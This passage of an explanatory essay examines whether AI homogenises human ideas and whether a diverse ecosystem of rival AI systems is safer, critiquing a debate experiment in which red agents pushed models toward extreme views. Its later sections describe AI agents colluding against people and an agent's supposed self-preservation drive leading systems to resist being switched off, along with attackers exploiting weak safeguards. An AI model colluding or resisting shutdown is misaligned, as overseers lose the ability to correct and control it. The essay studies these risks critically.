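| Half | 1.00 |
| Three-quarters | 0.81 |
| All | 0.50 |

A few AI ideas add variety because they differ from people's ideas, but as their share grows, their similarity to each other matters more. A small share of AI ideas adds variety whenever $D^2$ is greater than $V_p - V_a$, where $D$ is the distance between the average human idea and the average AI idea, and $V_p$ and $V_a$ are the variances of the human and AI ideas. If the AI ideas are both uniform and close to what people would have said, even a small share reduces variety. This measure is flawed because two tight clusters far apart score highly even though they contain only two ideas.

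Shiiku and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, arranged contributors in five-by-five grids and had them develop stories that passed between neighbours. Some grids contained only people, some only GPT-4o, and some both. The 879 human participants each contributed once. The AI-only grids had more varied stories at first, but the mixed grids overtook them in later rounds. The AI contributors were all the same model with the same instructions, so the result is evidence for keeping people in a creative process. It doesn't show what would happen if those people also consulted GPT-4o.

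A more speculative argument is that some sameness could help. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) proposes that AI, by standardising knowledge within each field, produces consistent pieces that people can combine across fields. A biologist could borrow a method from economics more easily if both fields described their methods the same way. In the paper, this benefit depends on how people use AI, since someone who accepts the first answer would not look for such combinations.

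### Wording, ideas and reasoning

Many of these studies measure similarity with text embeddings, which respond to both wording and ideas. The clearest evidence about wording comes from a separate study by Sourati and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Nature Asia's notice, they analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, academic papers and political speeches, and had three older models rewrite thousands of texts. The rewriting made the texts more alike in complexity and made an author's age, gender, personality or politics harder to infer.

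That loss can protect privacy, but it could also hide an early warning of Alzheimer's disease. People at risk may begin to drop small words such as "the" and "is", and an assistant may silently put them back. Even so, a person can have a model polish an essay without changing its argument. If everyone did this, writing would become more uniform, but people's ideas would stay as varied as before.

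Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening in the AI Era*, propose that AI makes wording more varied while making the underlying ideas more alike, and test this with the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants. For example, one applicant might write about a grandmother's kitchen and another about a lost football match, in very different language, but both might draw the same lesson about resilience. A measure that counted shared words would miss that similarity.

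According to Liu's summary, a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles found that their content and style became more similar after ChatGPT's release, while authors published more. The content may have become more similar partly because scientists moved into the same popular topics, including AI.

Much less is known about reasoning. Sourati and colleagues give a good example of what could be lost. Children of the Menominee, a Native American people, often group animals by their relationships in nature, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. Sourati and colleagues worry that models' tendency to explain everything in explicit steps could become the standard for people too. But much of their evidence on reasoning concerns how models reason, or how similar people's ideas are when they use AI.

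One study recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. Those who used a language model showed weaker coordination between brain regions, remembered less of their work and felt less ownership of it than people who used a search engine or worked alone. These results suggest that they were less engaged, but don't show that they reasoned more alike. To test that, researchers could have several hundred people use AI for a year, then give them problems that can be solved well in several ways, have them work without AI, and count the different methods they choose. They would also need a comparison group that avoided AI for that year, which may be hard to recruit.

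### Lasting effects and the wish to be different

De Rooij and Biskjaer found preliminary signs that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI. However, only a few of the studies in their analysis gave people a new creative task without the AI, and those people may simply have still had its examples in mind. According to Liu's summary, a biased assistant's influence on opinions was still detectable in surveys several weeks later, but opinions can change lastingly without any change in how people reason. Sourati and colleagues say that there are no long-term studies of how reliance on AI affects memory, abstraction or choice of reasoning strategy.

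Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, is more optimistic. In the *Nature* feature of 1 September 2026, as Liu summarises it, he points out that globalisation has reduced some large-scale measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, while new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. On this view, people's desire to be distinctive works against too much sameness. Some people already avoid words and sentence patterns that readers associate with AI, so that others won't think a machine wrote their text.

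This seems right for features that people can see. A phrase loses its appeal once everybody recognises it, just as fashions in clothes and baby names change. But people can't avoid a resemblance they don't know about. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study had no way of noticing that their plots were converging, and someone who removes a telltale word may leave the borrowed idea in place. People also have less reason to be distinctive in a complaint to a landlord than in a poem.

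### Developers' aims and users' habits

Developers say they don't want AI to make people think alike. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, asks them to be wary of homogenising or flattening the world's diversity and to support independent thinking. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and not to steer people in pursuit of an agenda.

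These are sensible aims for a single conversation, but homogenisation happens across many conversations. An assistant could respect every user's views and still suggest the same plot to a thousand novelists, none of whom would have reason to complain. To detect this, a developer would have to compare the answers different users receive and decide how much variety is enough.

Users can help counter this themselves, most simply by thinking before they ask. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that AI harms creativity most when people use it early in developing an idea, and that people who wrote unaided before turning to a model stayed more engaged. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews studies in which human groups did better when members first explored separately and only gradually began to share. Copying part of someone else's solution also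 preserved more variety than copying all of it. In Shi and colleagues' oversight tasks, people who saw a model's suggestions before answering caught far fewer of its mistakes.

Liu's summary recommends giving the model something other users don't have, such as one's own background or samples of one's own writing. It also describes work by researchers at Meta and MIT in which the model identifies the type of task and then chooses an instruction that encourages variety, such as asking for several ways to solve an algebra problem. Asking for alternatives does little to increase variety across a population unless people choose different ones.

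Nobody has shown that these habits preserve variety across a large population, and Sourati and colleagues list delayed use among the ideas that still need testing. Waiting also disadvantages less creative writers, who gained the most from starting with an AI-generated idea in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. A teacher could get some of both benefits by collecting a rough plan from each pupil before anyone opens a chatbot. The pupils could then use the chatbot to improve their stories, and the teacher could compare the finished versions with the plans to see what had disappeared.

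## Whether a varied population of AI systems is safer

A mistake that many AI systems share can do more damage when the systems move money or run equipment than when they suggest plots for stories. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists homogeneity and correlated failures among the dangers of interactions among many AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal. If a thousand agents run on one model, they all have that model's flaws, and an attacker who finds a way past its safeguards can use it on all of them. Variety seems the obvious remedy, and some researchers want AI systems to differ even in their goals.

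### An ecosystem of rivals

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently general AI system will always act in line with human values and interests. They propose having many partly aligned systems with different goals compete, cooperate and check one another, so that none comes to dominate. They compare this to a natural ecosystem and call the deliberate differences "agentic neurodivergence". If one system became harmful, people could side with the systems closest to human interests.

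The argument for impossibility starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues assume that a general AI must be at least that rich. It would therefore face questions its own rules can't settle and have to fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, which would make it unpredictable. A second system supervising the first would have the same limitation, and so would a third supervising the second.

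The other part relies on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs another program internally. The agent settles on one answer if that program stops and keeps changing its answer if it never does. A method that could predict, for every agent, whether its behaviour will settle would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

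### From the proof to the policy

This reasoning rules out a universal test. Rice's theorem, a related result, extends it to safety by showing that no single method can determine whether every possible program is safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) takes the theorem to mean that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs, but people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a program that answers every request with "no" will never explain how to make a bomb.

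Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result but draw a different conclusion. They point out that developers could build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations, and want alignment to follow from a system's design instead of being added afterwards. Nobody has built a leading language model this way, and doing so would require a precise definition of what people value. Still, they show that the theorem doesn't force anyone to choose rival systems over safer designs.

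The halting problem also applies only loosely to real products, because a chatbot with a limit on the length of its answers always stops. The practical obstacle is that there are far too many possible inputs to test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power of 5,000 different requests of 1,000 tokens. That is a good reason to doubt any guarantee of safety, but a system without a guarantee may still fail very rarely.

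The proof also counts against the proposed remedy. A group of interacting agents is a computation, so nobody has a general method for predicting whether the group will stay safe. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say in the supplement that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason as controlling it, yet their policy depends on agents steering one another. The sensible reading is that agents can influence each other without guaranteeing the result, but developers can also influence a model this way through training.

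Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, also considers perfect alignment unattainable, but he recommends aiming for agents whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. This is roughly what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. So the case for an ecosystem of rivals needs evidence that rivalry makes AI safer, which the impossibility proof can't provide.

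### Ten debates

To test their idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues held debates on ten ethical questions, once with a group of mostly commercial models and once with open ones. The first group included versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and LLaMA, and the second included smaller models such as openchat and codellama. One question asked for the best way to stop the exploitation of nature and animals, even if that meant radical changes to civilisation. Others concerned basic income, euthanasia and free speech. Some agents had roles, such as putting people first or maximising efficiency. The agents spoke in turn until they had made 50 comments, begun to repeat themselves or used up 45 minutes, and produced 1,029 comments in all.

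At three points in each debate, "red agents" tried to break up any consensus. A human expert in AI ethics did this in the commercial group. In the open group, the model Mistral-OpenOrca attacked human-centred values, while another model, TinyLlama, proposed extreme solutions such as government by AI.

The researchers tracked changes of opinion with a stability score for each comment:

$$0.4M + 0.3C + 0.3T$$

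$M$ is how close the comment's meaning is to the recent discussion. $C$ and $T$ are how close its complexity and emotional tone are to those of the agent's previous comment. A score below the topic's threshold counted as a change of opinion. The researchers attributed the change to a red agent if the comment was close to the red agent's in time and meaning, or if the agent's stability tended to shift after the red agent's arguments shifted.

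By this measure, the commercial models rarely changed their opinions, while the open models often did. The commercial models' comments formed at most five clusters of meaning, compared with more than twelve for the open models. Both groups stayed polite and mostly favoured protecting people.

The comparison is not a fair test of open against commercial models. The open models faced two AI red agents, while the commercial models faced one human. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say the second red agent probably explains some of the extra variability. The results list about twice as many open models as commercial ones, and more speakers can produce more clusters. ChatGPT rated how risky the comments were, including its own, and models tend to favour similar models when they judge. The supplement's list of open models omits openchat and Mistral-OpenOrca, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

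The stability score can also fall without any change of opinion. Suppose an agent repeats its view in an angry tone, so that $M$ is 0.9 and $C$ is 0.5, but its tone drops from 0.9 to −0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. $T$ is 1 minus the size of that drop, or −0.2, and the total is 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent is counted as having changed its opinion, although only its tone changed. An agent that kept its position while everyone else moved away could also score as unstable, because $M$ compares it with the recent discussion.

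### Easily changed, or resilient?

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that the open models' changeability is a source of resilience, because a group that can move among many views is less likely to settle permanently on a harmful one, and other agents can talk a changeable system out of a mistake. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) explains that the rigidity that made commercial models hard to push into harmful positions would also make them harder to correct if they were already off course. An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), called the commercial models "more resilient" because they withstood the red agents.

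Both uses of the word make sense, but the experiment tested only one. Its red agents pushed models towards contrarian or extreme positions. It did not test whether other models could steer a model away from a harmful goal it started with. If a changeable model follows whoever spoke last, it will accept a bad argument as readily as a good one.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) suggests a better standard, that revision should track "reasons rather than power". Researchers could give a model equally forceful good and bad arguments and count how often it changes its answer in response to each kind. A resilient model would often yield to the good arguments and seldom to the bad ones, while a model that was merely easily swayed would yield to both.

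The debates are also weak evidence about capable agents. They used chat models from around 2024, the smallest of which, TinyLlama, has only about a billion parameters. The planned design included resources and cooperative tasks, but the reported results cover only conversation. No debater could shut another down, take its resources or repair damage it had done. The debates tested whether one chatbot's text can sway another's, which doesn't show whether agents could stop a rival that was acting against people, perhaps while sounding cooperative.

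The concern that AI systems are easily influenced still applies to newer ones. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, found that agents built on language models typically respond much more strongly than people do to ordinary cues in how choices are presented. These cues improved some decisions and worsened others. Leading reasoning models were less affected, but at a substantial cost.

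### Different goals or different reasoning

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues define an agent's "neurotype" by what it optimises, such as the best overall outcome, obedience to moral rules, truth or novelty. In their account, this determines what the agent values and how it interprets information and acts. But two systems can have the same goal and still reason differently, just as two doctors trying to help the same patient can read a scan differently.

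Varying how AI systems reason can reduce their shared blind spots without giving any system a goal that people would reject. Suppose a hospital has two systems check prescriptions. Both aim to protect the patient, but one calculates how the drug will build up in the body and the other compares the case with past patients. If they disagree, at least one has probably made a mistake, and a doctor knows to look again. If the second system aimed to save money instead, the two could disagree without either being mistaken, so their disagreement would be a much less reliable sign of error.

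Giving AI systems different goals can protect against a badly chosen goal, which varying only their reasoning can't do. If the hospital has told both systems to minimise recorded side effects, both may avoid drugs that patients need, however differently they reason. A third system assigned to find harm the others overlook might notice the problem. It would need only a different task within a procedure that people control, as a defence lawyer has a different task from a prosecutor. Some of the agents in the ecosystem proposal would be indifferent to human interests, but this system wouldn't need to be.

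In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give a better reason to expect lasting differences in values. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time and information would agree. People who have thought carefully about fairness still disagree about whether it means equal shares, shares according to need or rewards for effort. Leibo and colleagues therefore want AI systems to fit the norms of the communities they serve and to be governed by many centres of authority.

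In their account, however, a divided society stays peaceful because it has courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise. An assistant for a religious school and one for a trade union could follow different customs while obeying the same court order. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues reject a central orchestrator for their ecosystem because it would be one more agent that nobody could fully control. But courts settle disputes even though nobody fully controls judges. Leibo and colleagues treat worries about power-seeking AI as part of the general problem of concentrated power, which people have usually tried to limit with institutions as well as rivals.

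### When one failure is enough

According to the supplement, the probability that every agent becomes harmful falls exponentially as the number of agents grows, assuming they have "orthogonal objectives". The calculation requires the agents to fail independently, but agents with unrelated goals can still share training text, software or a weakness to the same attack. It also covers only harm that requires every agent to fail.

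Suppose three systems each fail 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together only 0.1 per cent of the time, as with the three lenders earlier, but at least one fails 27.1 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). In the middle column of the table, a shared cause makes all three fail together in 5 per cent of cases, and their other failures are independent.

| | Independent | Partly shared cause | Identical copies |
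|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| At least two fail | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| At least one fails | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |

The first row applies if three systems must all approve a bank transfer. Variety helps a great deal in this case, though a shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit. The last row applies if each system can make transfers alone, or if each relies on the previous one's output. Identical copies are then safer because they have fewer separate ways to go wrong.

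The average number of failures among the three systems is 0.3 in every column, so variety changes only how often the systems fail together. Variety helps if three simultaneous failures do more than three times the harm of one, as when a city can cope with losing one power station but not all of them. It makes things worse if one failure does as much harm as three.

Supporters of an ecosystem can reply that the other systems would contain a failure. If each system fails 10 per cent of the time, identical copies fail together 10 per cent of the time, while at least one of three independent systems fails 27.1 per cent of the time. The independent systems are therefore safer only if they contain more than 63 per cent of those incidents. Nobody has measured how often capable agents contain each other's failures, and the ten debates couldn't have measured it.

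### The price of variety

The case where one failure is enough to cause harm matters more because Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think AI is unlikely to develop its own intent to harm humanity, and regard human misuse as the main risk. Someone who wants help with a fraud can try different systems until one complies, so the least safe system determines the outcome. Hammond and colleagues also list attacks that combine different kinds of agents. For example, an attacker might use a capable model with strong safeguards for the parts of a task that look harmless, and a model with weak safeguards for the rest.

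Each additional design also needs its own testing and security. Suppose a developer could spend its budget on one system that fails 2 per cent of the time, or on three that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If harm requires all three to fail, the three systems would be safer than the one if their failures were independent, since they would all fail together only 0.1 per cent of the time. With the partly shared cause in the table, that figure would be 5 per cent, and the single system would be safer. Reducing each system's failure rate, unlike adding systems, helps in every scenario. If three independent systems each failed 1 per cent of the time, all three would fail together once in a million cases, and at least one would fail in about 3 per cent of cases.

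Testing each design separately isn't enough to show that a varied population is safe. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), tests of single agents can't predict collusion, information leaks between agents or errors that spread from one agent to another. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly as designs are added. Three designs can form three pairs, but ten can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Each system is also harder to check if people can't follow its unfamiliar reasoning.

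Rival AI systems may also cooperate against the people they are supposed to protect. Hammond and colleagues warn that such collusion could undermine safety schemes that set AI systems against each other. Systems with different final goals might still collude. Minai expects any generally intelligent agent to have a drive for self-preservation. If he is right, an agent that wants to protect forests and one that wants to maximise profits might both gain from making it harder for people to switch them off.

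Even a stable balance might be bad for people. Wolves and deer can keep each other's numbers in check, but this doesn't protect the other species in the forest, and most species that ever lived are extinct. Hammond and colleagues write that agents aligned with their own users can still come into conflict if those users' interests differ. Two evenly matched military systems might prevent either side from winning while both systems go on destroying cities.

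These drawbacks are smaller when different systems are used only for checking. The hospital could have one well-tested system propose prescriptions and let two systems with different training block them but not write their own. A dangerous prescription would then reach a patient only if all three systems failed, and a faulty checker could do little harm beyond delaying treatment. If each checker independently blocked 5 per cent of good prescriptions by mistake, about 10 per cent of good prescriptions would need a doctor's review. The hospital would have to employ enough doctors to review them properly, because overworked doctors would soon start approving everything.
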